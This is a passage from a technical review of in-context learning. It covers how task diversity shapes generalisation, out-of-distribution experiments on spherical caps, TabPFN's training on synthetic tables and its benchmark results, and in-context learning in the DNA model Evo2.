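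To specialise, a model must estimate D(K − 1) numbers from its training data. If training supplies N documents of T words, the best possible learner still has an excess loss of about

D(K − 1) / (2NT)

per word. In one of their experiments, with 512 topics and 32 words, there are 15,872 numbers to estimate, and ten times as many training words still leave an excess of about 0.05 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). The generalising solution requires only a map from word counts to predictions, with K² or 1,024 parameters, and the data it needs don't depend on the number of topics. A model can therefore acquire it early and lose it later. Trained transformers followed this pattern closely. Their loss on new topics first fell and then rose as the training set grew.

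Raising the number of topics widens the window in which the model can learn new ones, while adding documents about the same topics eventually closes it. Two other theoretical papers find similar effects of the number of tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on test data rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) holds the total amount of data fixed and finds that more tasks narrow the gap in performance between seen and unseen tasks. With more tasks, a learner with fixed features loses some accuracy on the training tasks, while one that can form its own features mostly just improves on the unseen ones.

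It is less clear whether training always leads to memorisation eventually. Raventós and colleagues found that, above the threshold, longer training only strengthened generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models drift slowly toward memorising even with many tasks, though they allow that the time needed could become infinite. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile these findings by examining the circuits inside a network.

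Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next of ten states depends only on the current one. To trace a circuit, they cut one internal connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The generalising circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and identifies which states followed them. The memorising circuit builds a summary of the whole sequence, uses it to identify which training chain produced the data, and retrieves that chain's stored probabilities.

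Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. The lower one depends on which circuit forms first during training. The generalising circuit takes the same time to form however many chains there are, and below this threshold the memorising circuit forms before it. Between the thresholds, the model generalises for a while and then memorises. This period of generalisation grows without limit as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network apparently can't store the chains reliably and goes on generalising however long it trains.

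An upper threshold set by capacity would explain why larger networks need more tasks before they generalise. Lasting generalisation in a small model would then not guarantee it in a large one trained on the same tasks. However, Gibson and colleagues infer the upper threshold partly from how quickly the delay grows, so the claim that generalisation lasts forever is an extrapolation.

### Training on part of a sphere

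Except in Kirsch and colleagues' tests on other datasets, the new tasks in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A training set of 30,000 vectors drawn from a bell curve includes vectors pointing in every general direction. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues instead removed a whole region of tasks from training and tested the model on tasks from that region.

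Goddard and colleagues made each task a vector w of length one in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They fixed one direction as the pole and trained only on vectors within an angle φ of it, which form a cap like the part of the globe north of some latitude. At φ = 90° the cap is a hemisphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. Each sequence gave the model up to 50 examples of y = w·x for a new vector from the cap, so the supply of distinct tasks never ran out. They trained twelve models, with φ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on narrow bands at various distances from the pole.

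Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new vectors inside the cap and worse outside it. For caps of about 120° or more, error was low and about the same at every distance from the pole. With noise of variance 0.25 in the outputs, this switch came at about 135°. Some transfer appeared at smaller caps, from 45° upward. On vectors 175° from the pole, almost directly opposite it, these models did better than the Bayesian ideal, though not nearly as well as models trained on caps above the switch.

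The Bayesian ideal for a cap can't make this switch at any angle below 180°. It gives zero prior weight to every vector outside the cap, so its estimate of w is always an average of vectors in the cap. With many examples, the best it can do is to settle near the closest one. Suppose that the true vector points directly away from the pole. The closest vector in a 120° cap is then 60° away. With the inputs used here, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between the estimate and the true vector, which is

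2 − 2 cos 60° = 1.

A model that always predicted zero would do equally well. The transformer can succeed here only because it has not learned the ideal solution to its training problem.

For small caps, specialising helps when examples are scarce. If all the training vectors lie within 15° of the pole, a model that always guesses the pole has a squared error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15°, or about 0.07, before seeing any examples. Least squares starts with an error of 1. With fewer than ten exact examples, it can recover only the part of w that lies in the directions it has observed, so its average error after five examples is still about 0.5. Goddard and colleagues found that their trained models also beat least squares on short inputs when the cap was small. With enough examples, however, the 15° model was less accurate than least squares, even inside its own cap.

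They then restricted the number of tasks as well as the angle, training 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 distinct vectors from caps of each size. Models trained on too few vectors failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Models trained on enough vectors from a small cap succeeded inside it but failed outside. To succeed on the rest of the sphere, models needed both a wide cap and many tasks, though more of one could partly make up for less of the other. The number of layers made no difference to the angle needed, at least between two and ten.

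### How narrow the training was

A 120° cap sounds like two thirds of the sphere, but in ten dimensions it is nearly all of it. The points at angle θ from the pole form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose size in this case is proportional to sin⁸θ. The share of the sphere inside a cap is therefore

∫₀^φ sin⁸θ dθ ÷ ∫₀^π sin⁸θ dθ.

Almost all of the surface lies close to the equator because sin⁸θ is tiny except near 90°. The table compares ten dimensions with three, where the share is (1 − cos φ)/2.

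| Half-angle of cap | Share in ten dimensions | Share in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | under 0.0001% | 1.7% |
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 94% | 75% |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% |

The model that mastered the whole sphere had trained on about 94% of it, and with noise it needed more than 99%. Few tasks picked at random from the full sphere would therefore fall outside the part it trained on. Models trained on a very small part, such as the 45° cap, transferred only partially.

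Knowing that w lies in a 120° cap also provides very little information. It rules out 6% of the possibilities, or about 0.09 bits, compared with about 7 bits for a 45° cap. If networks trade loss against complexity, as Wurgaft and colleagues propose, a model would gain little from including the boundary of so large a cap in a procedure that works without it. Noisy examples never determine w completely, so noise would make the boundary more useful, which may be why the switch then requires a wider cap.

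Area can't be the whole explanation, though, because Goddard and colleagues also found the switch at about 120° in three dimensions, where the cap leaves out a quarter of the sphere. The angle itself seems to matter, and nobody has yet derived its value.

The test tasks were also less foreign than the word "out-of-distribution" suggests. They had the same inputs and the same number of examples, and every one of them was linear. This matters because of how least squares works. Its prediction for a new input x′ is a weighted sum Σ cⱼyⱼ of the example outputs, with weights cⱼ that depend only on the inputs. On exact data, yⱼ = w·xⱼ, so the error of any procedure of this form is

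w · (Σ cⱼxⱼ − x′).

The error is linear in w, so if it is zero for ten linearly independent vectors, it is zero for all vectors. Even a 15° cap contains ten such vectors, so a procedure of this kind that is exactly right on the cap must be right on the whole sphere.

A trained model is never exactly right, and a small error on a narrow cap can grow large on the far side of the sphere. A wide cap leaves less room for the error to grow. The argument makes the success on the sphere less surprising, because the simplest accurate method for the training tasks also works for all the others. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find that method even though a solution with lower training loss exists.

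Goddard and colleagues also tested tasks other than linear regression. When the model had to predict one of two classes instead of a number, the switch came at about 135°. They also used small neural networks with 12 weights as the hidden functions. The switch again came at about 135° when they drew each layer's weights from a separate sphere, but at about 60° when they drew all 12 from a single sphere. A 60° cap covers only about 4% of that sphere's surface.

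That last case looks like transfer from much narrower training, but it is hard to interpret. Different settings of the weights can produce the same function, for instance when two hidden units are swapped, so a small share of the possible weights may cover a much larger share of the possible functions. The error also still varied somewhat with the test angle after the switch. Goddard and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they left the tasks unchanged and drew the inputs x from a cap. They saw a similar but less regular switch at about 105°, which suggests that variety in the inputs matters too.

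### Combined, rare and unseen kinds of task

Tests that change the kind of function have gone less well. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of function families. One mixture contained linear functions that use all 20 coefficients and others that use only two. After 16 examples, the model did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so it had learned to identify which family the examples came from.

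Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they became erratic and bore little relation to the examples. The model could fit a line or a wave but had no procedure for fitting both at once.

They also tested waves of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 in a billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed on the extreme ones. Li and Teng's theorem allows this kind of failure on rare tasks.

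The models were small and trained on two families at a time, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do after training on hundreds of families. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded only that broad coverage of functions is critical for general in-context learning. Their experiment does show that variety within each family is not enough. The model had seen an enormous number of lines and waves, but never the two together, so nothing in training rewarded a method for separating them.

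Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, propose a general condition for success in linear regression: the test vector must lie in the *span* of the training vectors, meaning that some weighted sum of them produces it. They prove this for a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. In the simplest case, each training vector comes from one of two separate subspaces (lower-dimensional slices of the space). The test vectors come from a subspace between them, where training vectors have zero probability of appearing. With enough examples, the model's error on the test vectors still falls to the noise level.

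Outside the span the result is different. If the test subspace makes an angle θ with the span, and the span has q dimensions, the error approaches

q sin²θ + σ²,

however many examples the model receives. At 90° this is the error of a model that always predicts zero. Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in a six-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type. It also agrees with a result that Goddard and colleagues cite, in which Hill, Eyre and Creager found that transformers failed on vectors orthogonal to those in training.

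Part of the theorem follows from the choice of model. The simplified transformer's prediction is a weighted sum of the example outputs, so by the argument above it can't succeed on the training subspaces and fail between them. The experiment with the full transformer is better evidence because nothing forces that model to behave this way.

A model can fail even on functions within the span of its training functions. Every cap used by Goddard and colleagues, including the 15° one, spans all ten dimensions, yet models trained on small caps failed on the rest of the sphere. Yadlowsky and colleagues' model likewise couldn't learn the sum of a line and a wave, although this is a weighted sum of training functions. For linear functions, a model can be expected to learn from examples, at most, the functions within the span. How much of the span it covers depends on whether training favoured a general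 method over a specialised one.

Kwon and colleagues also found that variety can speed up outer training. This is compatible with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that more tasks lengthen the plateau, because the two groups varied different things. Kirsch and colleagues added more scrambled versions of the same problem, which left less for the model to memorise at the start. Kwon and colleagues mixed groups of tasks that shared some directions. Because the shared directions appeared in every group, they produced a stronger training signal. The model learned them first and then quickly learned the rest. A transformer trained jointly on ordinary linear functions, sparse ones and a simple nonlinear family likewise left its plateau sooner than transformers trained on each family alone.

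With natural data, researchers can withhold a whole subject area from training, though they can't calculate spans or angles. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) used 30 image datasets from ten domains, including plants, vehicles, microscopy and satellite pictures. They trained a transformer on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, giving it five labelled examples of each of five classes. Training on many small datasets from different domains worked about as well as training on one large dataset, and sometimes better. When they introduced the datasets one after another, performance kept improving.

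The withheld domain was new to the transformer but not entirely new to the system, which included a separate network already trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. That network turned each picture into features, and the transformer learned to compare them. The experiment supports the claim that varied tasks help a transformer learn how to use examples, but the ability to distinguish one plant or vehicle from another came largely from the separate network's earlier training on a broad collection of photographs.

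## TabPFN: trained on synthetic tables, used on real ones

TabPFN is a family of transformers that predict the missing entries in one column of a table. Unlike the transformer in the image experiment above, which had help from a network trained on real data, TabPFN trains only on tables generated by a computer program. People nevertheless use it on hospital records, factory measurements and chemical properties.

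A hospital's table might have one row per patient, with columns for age, blood pressure and test results, and a last column for whether the patient recovered. The hospital knows whether past patients recovered and wants to predict whether new ones will. The last column is the *target*, and the other columns are the *features*. Analysts usually train a new model on each such table. The standard choice has long been *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and CatBoost are well-known programs for training them. TabPFN instead takes the whole table as input and predicts the missing targets without changing its weights.

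### Inventing tables to train on

Each training table comes from a *structural causal model*. This is a set of variables in which every variable equals some function of its direct causes and a random noise term:

xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of xᵢ, εᵢ).

The arrows from causes to effects never form a loop, so a program can start with the variables that have no causes and calculate the rest in order. Here is a small example with four variables:

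- x₁ = ε₁
- x₂ = ε₂
- x₃ = x₁² + 0.1 ε₃
- x₄ = x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.1 ε₄

Each draw of the four noise terms produces one row, so a thousand draws produce a thousand-row table. Suppose the program keeps x₁ and x₂ as features and makes x₄ the target. A good learner then has to infer from the rows that the target is roughly x₂ − 2x₁², even though x₃ is not in the table. If the features are x₂ and x₄ and the target is x₃, the learner has to infer a cause from its effect.

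Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company that develops the models, describes how its generator works. Outer training repeats these steps:

1. The program chooses the size of the table and draws a random causal graph, along with random functions that combine causes into effects.
2. It calculates every variable for every row, then picks some variables as features and one as the target.
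3. It divides the rows into two groups and hides the targets in the second group.
4. The transformer reads both groups and gives probabilities for the hidden targets. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the true values more probable.

The penalty for each hidden target is the log loss, so an ideally trained network would predict by Bayesian inference, with the table-generating program as its prior. A network trained this way is called a *prior-data fitted network*, the "PFN" in TabPFN. *TabClustPFN* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables.

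TabPFN's prior is a program that its developers can read and change, unlike a language model's prior. But real tables don't come from that program, so there is no theoretical guarantee that the prior gives useful weight to the processes behind real data.

### From a thousand rows to a million

At run time, TabPFN-3 first processes each column to see how its values are distributed. It then compresses each row into a single list of numbers, and finally compares the rows to be predicted with the labelled ones. In classification, where the target is a category, the prediction is a weighted average of the known labels:

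p = Σₙ αₙ yₙ.

The weights αₙ sum to one and are larger for labelled rows that the network represents as similar to the new row. If three past patients have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the second failed to recover, the predicted chance of recovery is 0.7. The network determines similarity separately for each table. For numerical targets, a different output layer gives probabilities for a series of ranges. By default, the software averages eight predictions, each from a differently arranged or rescaled version of the table.

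The table below lists the main versions. Where it gives two weight counts, the first is for classification and the second for numerical targets.

| Version | Rows | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 and 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 and 10 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 and 58 million |
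| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

These ranges are the developers' recommendations. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gave that version's range as up to 50,000 rows, and the company later raised the limit to 100,000. TabPFN-3 can take more features when there are fewer rows, up to 2,000 features with 100,000 rows or 20,000 with 1,000 rows.

Much of the increase in rows came from a design that needs less computation. Version 2.5 compares rows separately for different groups of features, so its computation grows with the number of features times the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3 compresses each row before comparing it with others, so the computation in the most demanding step no longer depends on the number of features. It is still small, with less than a three-thousandth as many weights as GPT-3.

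Several other groups have built models of the same kind, including TabICLv2 (28 million weights), EXAONE Tabular (21 million) and Google's TabFM (1.6 billion). Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, trained another, first on synthetic tables alone and then on an equal mixture of synthetic and real ones. The second stage cut the average error on 38 real datasets from 0.169 to 0.162, but it also introduced larger tables, so the real data may not account for all of the improvement. The model already worked well after training on synthetic tables alone.

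### Results on real tables

Removing some of a real table's labelled rows is one way to check that TabPFN-3 learns from them. *Closing the Context Gap* (Zeldes, 2026) did this on 38 classification datasets, giving the model between 10% and 50% of the rows. The model did better with all the rows in 185 of 190 comparisons. TabPFN-3 can therefore learn from these datasets, although its outer training included none of them.

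Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 also outperforms models trained specifically for each table. Its main evidence comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets with up to 100,000 rows. The benchmark's creators selected these datasets from 1,053 candidates as representative of practical problems. Without any tuning, TabPFN-3 won more than 80% of comparisons with tuned versions of three leading tree programs. It won 56% of comparisons with AutoGluon, which spent four hours tuning and combining many models. On 274 datasets from another benchmark, TALENT, it had the best average rank.

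Two of TabArena's four maintainers are affiliated with Prior Labs, but other researchers have run the models too. Grabocka, who was promoting a rival model, compared five leading models on TabArena's 38 classification datasets. TabPFN-3 came fourth, behind TabFM, FTFM and EXAONE Tabular. The differences were small, with average errors between 0.161 and 0.167. TabFM and EXAONE Tabular appeared after TabPFN-3, so this ranking doesn't contradict the claim that TabPFN-3 led the field in May.

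Larger tables are a bigger problem. Prior Labs tested TabPFN-3 on 13 datasets it chose itself, with 100,000 to a million rows and at most 200 features. TabPFN-3 beat tree models that were each tuned for eight hours. But in *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) found that it fell far behind conventional models on 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. Some of these researchers work for Prior Labs, so they had no obvious motive to make its model look bad.

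TabPFN-3 also did poorly in Grabocka's figures for 13 large classification datasets from the same benchmark, BeyondArena. The figures are Elo ratings, which summarise how often each method beats the others, with XGBoost at its default settings fixed at 1,000. TabPFN-3 was rated 912, compared with 1,237 for tuned CatBoost and 1,285 for a tuned neural network called RealMLP. On the usual Elo scale, CatBoost's lead over TabPFN-3 implies it would win about 87% of direct comparisons. The 200-feature limit in Prior Labs' own test may explain part of the disagreement. So although TabPFN-3 can process a million rows, it may do worse than a conventional model at that size.

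Purucker and colleagues found that models like TabPFN clearly beat conventional ones on half of the 142 datasets in BeyondArena and at least matched them on another fifth. Only two of the properties they examined significantly predicted poor results: more than 100,000 rows, and *grouped* data, in which the rows to be predicted come from a source with no labelled rows, such as a new hospital.

### When new rows differ from the labelled ones

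Grouped data are difficult because patterns in the hospitals with labelled rows may not hold in the new one. A synthetic generator can produce tables whose labelled and unlabelled rows differ, and a model trained on them can learn to allow for the difference. An out-of-distribution task poses a different difficulty, because outer training could not have produced it.

Prior Labs has repeatedly extended its generator in this way. TabPFN-2.5 performed poorly on rapidly oscillating functions, so the developers improved the generator's wave-like functions for TabPFN-3. They also added tables whose rows change over time and tables that require extrapolation. After BeyondArena tests showed the weakness on grouped data, they added tables in which the hidden targets belong to a different group from the labelled ones. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports better results than TabPFN-3 in every category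 of BeyondArena, including grouped data. These gains can't be credited to the new tables alone, because the company also quadrupled the number of weights and changed how the model encodes each cell.

Even in Prior Labs' own evaluation, tuned neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets. On grouped and time-ordered datasets with at most 100,000 rows, it matched the best conventional models. For some of the grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its model the column identifying each row's group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes. That procedure may have been unfair to TabPFN, since Purucker and colleagues found that TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially without it.

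In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on three real datasets with deliberate differences between the labelled rows and the new ones. In the first, the models predicted who voted in the southern United States from labelled examples from other parts of the country. In the second, they predicted which children had high levels of lead in their blood, and the labelled and new rows covered households at different poverty levels. In the third, a dataset of home-equity loans, the share of borrowers who repaid differed between the labelled and new rows.

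The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. All the models scored lower on the shifted rows, by 0.003 to 0.060. The drops were largest for the lead data and smallest for the voter data. Loza and colleagues didn't test conventional models for comparison, so the results don't show whether TabPFN handles such changes better or worse than they do. Their comparison of real and synthetic training data is also unreliable, because it counts TabPFN-3 as trained on real data.

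Sometimes the model itself causes the change. If a bank uses TabPFN to score loan applications, applicants may alter the income or expenses they report in order to score higher. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, model an applicant with true features x who reports the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − λ c(x, x′),

where f is the model's score, c is the cost of the change and λ sets how much that cost matters. The synthetic prior contains no such behaviour. In their experiments, TabPFN's accuracy fell as the share of manipulated rows rose.

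Lv and colleagues prove that more examples can't make up for zero prior weight here either, if the right answers for the manipulated tasks differ by a fixed margin from those for every task in the prior. They improved TabPFN's predictions without changing its weights, by simulating how people would respond and adding the altered rows to the labelled examples. At least part of the failure therefore came from missing examples, which a user can supply if the manipulation is predictable.

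### Uses and added components

Prior Labs has collected more than 200 published applications of TabPFN, including 98 in health and the life sciences, 41 in manufacturing and industry, 24 in energy and utilities, and 7 in finance. The rest range from crop yields to lunar soil. The list shows where people have tried the model but not how often it beat the alternatives, so direct comparisons are more informative.

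Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues made such a comparison in chemistry in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026). They predicted three properties of explosives and other materials, dividing the compounds into groups and holding out each group in turn for testing. The table gives the typical prediction error, so lower is better.

| Property | Compounds | TabPFN-3 | Tuned XGBoost | Best earlier model |
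|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to impact (log joules) | 516 | 0.279 | 0.320 | 0.304 |
| Decomposition temperature (kelvin) | 565 | 49.4 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Crystal density (g/cm³) | 12,792 | 0.0325 | 0.0361 | 0.0470 |

This is strong evidence that the learned procedure works in a field that had no part in outer training. But TabPFN can't take a molecular structure as input, so Glomsrud and colleagues first had to describe each molecule by a list of numbers, such as counts of its atoms. They also tried numbers produced by a neural network trained on molecules, but TabPFN predicted sensitivity and decomposition temperature better from the hand-designed list.

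Other uses require a specialised version of the model or additional software:

- **Time series.** For forecasting, Prior Labs fine-tuned TabPFN-3 on synthetic series. On a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, the resulting model had the second-highest average skill score, behind Chronos-2, a model trained on real series. The general TabPFN-3.5 later beat the specialised version without any such fine-tuning.
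- **Relational data.** Companies often store data in several linked tables. Additional software has to combine these into one table before TabPFN can use them. With it, TabPFN-3 led the general-purpose models on a standard benchmark, but a network trained separately for each task did better.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Here a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Prior Labs lists ICR-RL, a 2026 method that uses in-context regression as part of a larger reinforcement-learning algorithm.
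- **Text and images.** The open version of TabPFN-3 accepts only numbers and categories, while a commercial version also reads text. In Prior Labs' tests of TabPFN-3.5, images first went through a separate network that turned them into numbers.

Prior Labs also offers specialised files for data that differ from the labelled rows. According to its *Add v3 OOD checkpoints + README rows*, these files have the same weights as the standard model, so they contain the same learner. They change only how the software rescales the table before the model receives it.

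### What a single table can't express

TabPFN-3 can distinguish at most 160 classes. The formula that averages known labels would work for any number of classes, but the model also needs a learned code for each one, and Prior Labs trained it with only 160. Raising the limit would add few weights but require retraining the model.

The need for a target column is a more basic restriction. In *clustering*, for example, an analyst wants to divide customers into natural groups without any labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues built TabClustPFN for this task. The synthetic data had to convey what counts as a group, since there were no labels to show it, and the model also had to infer the number of groups. They also needed a loss that doesn't depend on how the groups are numbered, because the numbering is arbitrary.

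Researchers started from part of TabICL, the predecessor of TabICLv2, and trained a new clustering model on about five million synthetic tables. Training took roughly 92 GPU-hours, and the model outperformed existing clustering methods on 44 real datasets. Moving to a new form of problem therefore took little compute, but people had to design new training data and a new loss, then run outer training again. Giving TabPFN more labelled rows could not have taught it to cluster, because clustering has no labels.

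People can use TabPFN on a new subject without retraining it, because the core model receives a table's values without the meaning of its column names. It receives both blood pressures and engine temperatures as numbers. People contribute the knowledge of medicine or engines when they decide what to measure and which column to predict. TabPFN can therefore learn tasks from a very wide range of subjects, as long as someone can express each task as rows of features with a target to predict.

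## In-context learning in models trained on DNA and on text

Evo2 is a family of models trained on DNA, which is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. Its outer training consisted of predicting the next nucleotide, across at least a trillion nucleotides. Nobody designed Evo2 to learn from examples or chose its training data for that purpose, as Prior Labs did with TabPFN. Researchers have mostly studied it for biological uses, such as estimating the effects of mutations.

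In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo2 could also learn from examples that have nothing to do with biology. Almost all earlier evidence that in-context learning can emerge without explicit training came from models of human language, so some special property of language might have been responsible.

### Hidden rules written in nucleotides

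Each task was a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits (0s and 1s) into another. Breslow and colleagues started with 30 simple operations, such as reversing the string, flipping every bit, or filling the string with its most common bit. They had GPT-5-Codex, a programming model, combine these operations in pairs. This gave 100 rules in all, no two of which give the same output for every input.

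Each trial used two randomly chosen nucleotides to stand for 0 and 1, and a third to separate the examples. Nothing marked where an input ended and its output began. Qwen3, a family of language models, received the same problems written in randomly chosen digits. The largest models compared, Evo2 with 40 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, took roughly similar amounts of computation to train.

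One of the rules flips every bit and then sets the first four to 0. Suppose that T stands for 0, A stands for 1 and G is the separator:

| | Input | After flipping | Output | In nucleotides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 11001010 | 00110101 | 00000101 | AATTATAT TTTTTATA |
| Example 2 | 00111100 | 11000011 | 00000011 | TTAAAATT TTTTTTAA |
| Example 3 | 10010110 | 01101001 | 00001001 | ATTATAAT TTTTATTA |
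| Query | 01100001 | 10011110 | 00001110 | TAATTTTA ? |

The model receives only one unbroken string:

AATTATATTTTTTATAGTTAAAATTTTTTTTAAGATTATAATTTTTATTAGTAATTTTA

The right continuation is TTTTAAAT, because the first four letters of every output are T and each of the last four is the opposite of the letter in the same place in the input. An answer counted as correct only if all eight letters were right. Given 128 examples of this rule, the largest Evo2 model was right in seven of eight trials and the largest Qwen3 model in two.

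### How accuracy grew with more examples

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all 100 rules. The standard errors are between two and four percentage points.

| Model | 1 example | 8 examples | 32 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
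| Evo2, 1 billion | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each doubling added a similar amount. The largest Evo2 model gained an average of about 3.7 points per doubling. Qwen3 kept improving with size, but Evo2 gained almost nothing beyond 7 billion weights.

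About a quarter of the correct answers were all 0s or all 1s, so a model could sometimes be right by guessing. Such guesses explain much of the accuracy with a single example. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a method that always gives the most common output among the examples. That method did not improve with more examples. The largest Evo2 model clearly beat it from 16 examples onward, and every Qwen3 model except the smallest did so with 128.

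These scores are still low for such simple rules. Only 256 different inputs exist, so a model given 128 examples has already seen half of them. Ambiguous examples can't be the main reason for the low scores. Breslow and colleagues counted the wrong answers that would have been right under another rule on their list that also fitted the examples. For one Qwen3 model, these fell from 16% with one example to less than 1% with eight.

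A model could also reach a similar average without working out the rule. With 128 examples, nearly every query differs from some earlier input in only one bit, and the model could copy that input's output. If a rule uses four of the eight bits, the copied output is right about half the time, because half of all one-bit changes don't affect the output. Over the 100 rules, copying would be right about 37% of the time, close to what the largest models achieved. Copying would still be a learning algorithm, since it improves with more examples.

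Results on individual rules show that Evo2 does more than copy the outputs of earlier examples. When the rule is to flip every bit, each input has a different output, so the correct answer to the query never appears among the earlier outputs. The largest Evo2 model still answered correctly in five of eight trials, and it did equally well on the rule that returns the input unchanged.

The largest Qwen3 model got none of eight trials right on the flipping rule and one of eight right on the rule that leaves the input unchanged. It did better than Evo2 on some rules that shift the string to the right and on some that depend on counting the 1s. With only eight trials per rule, small differences between the models on a single rule mean little.

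Breslow and colleagues do not conclude that Evo2 is the better learner, because the comparison favored it. Evo2 was trained entirely on long sequences of a few repeated symbols, whereas long runs of the same few digits are rare in text. Its architecture is also especially good at long DNA sequences. Qwen3 performed dramatically better when they wrote the bits as 0 and 1, but that version favored Qwen3, which had seen operations on bit strings in training. Qwen3 also easily learned to repeat its input when arrows and line breaks marked off the examples. The experiment therefore establishes that Evo2 can learn in context, but provides little evidence about how the two families compare.

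### Recognising promoters from labelled examples

Breslow and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-weight Evo2 model on a biological task, classifying sequences of 251 human nucleotides as promoters or non-promoters. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. They left out promoters containing the TATA box, a well-known marker that would have made the task too easy.

Each example was a DNA sequence followed by its label, a run of 24 identical nucleotides. The nucleotides for "promoter" and "not a promoter" were chosen afresh in each trial. The model's answer was the label to which it assigned the higher probability when each was added to the end of the new sequence.

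Accuracy was 48.2% with one example, about the same as tossing a coin. It rose to 63.6% with 16 examples and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples reduced accuracy to 50.2%, so the improvement depended on pairing sequences with the correct labels.

The model had to learn from the examples which nucleotide meant "promoter", but it may already have represented the difference between promoters and other DNA. If so, the examples mainly showed which distinction to use and how to label it. The task is therefore weaker evidence of learning something new than the bit strings are, but it shows that in-context learning is of some use on real sequences.

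### Why in-context learning emerges

Some explanations of in-context learning are based on the statistics of the training data. Text often contains parallel phrases, and a rare word that has appeared once is likely to appear again soon. A model that predicts such text well must use what came earlier. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that even learning to work out what a pronoun refers to may contribute to in-context learning. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The reader has to connect each object with a property the sentence only implies, then use that connection later.

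Another explanation is compression. Because a model can't store every sequence in a huge training set, training favours compact methods, such as inferring a pattern from context. Other researchers have asked whether in-context learning requires the transformer architecture.

Evo2 is evidence against any explanation of in-context learning that applies only to human language. It mixes attention, which transformers use to compare distant parts of the input, with layers that combine nearby positions, so it is not a pure transformer.

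Breslow and colleagues think their results favour compression as the explanation for in-context learning. The results fit that explanation, but they don't exclude one based on data statistics, since genomes, like text, contain repeats and recurring motifs. They accept that properties shared by text and DNA may contribute. They later found no in-context learning in a chess model, which also suggests that predicting structured data is not always enough to produce it.

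### The case for task retrieval

Nobody chose the training tasks of an emergent learner, so when a language model does well after a few examples, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a new task or retrieved one it had already learned in training.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that a model trained on a mixture of tasks can perform any of them efficiently from examples in its input. They concluded that in this setting, the examples identify the task more than they teach it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a camp of researchers who hold this view.

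Bayes' rule shows how quickly examples can identify a task. Let t* be the correct task and t a rival. After an instruction i and N examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of t* is

log [π(t*) / π(t)] + log [p(i | t*) / p(i | t)] + Σₙ log [p(xₙ, yₙ | t*) / p(xₙ, yₙ | t)],

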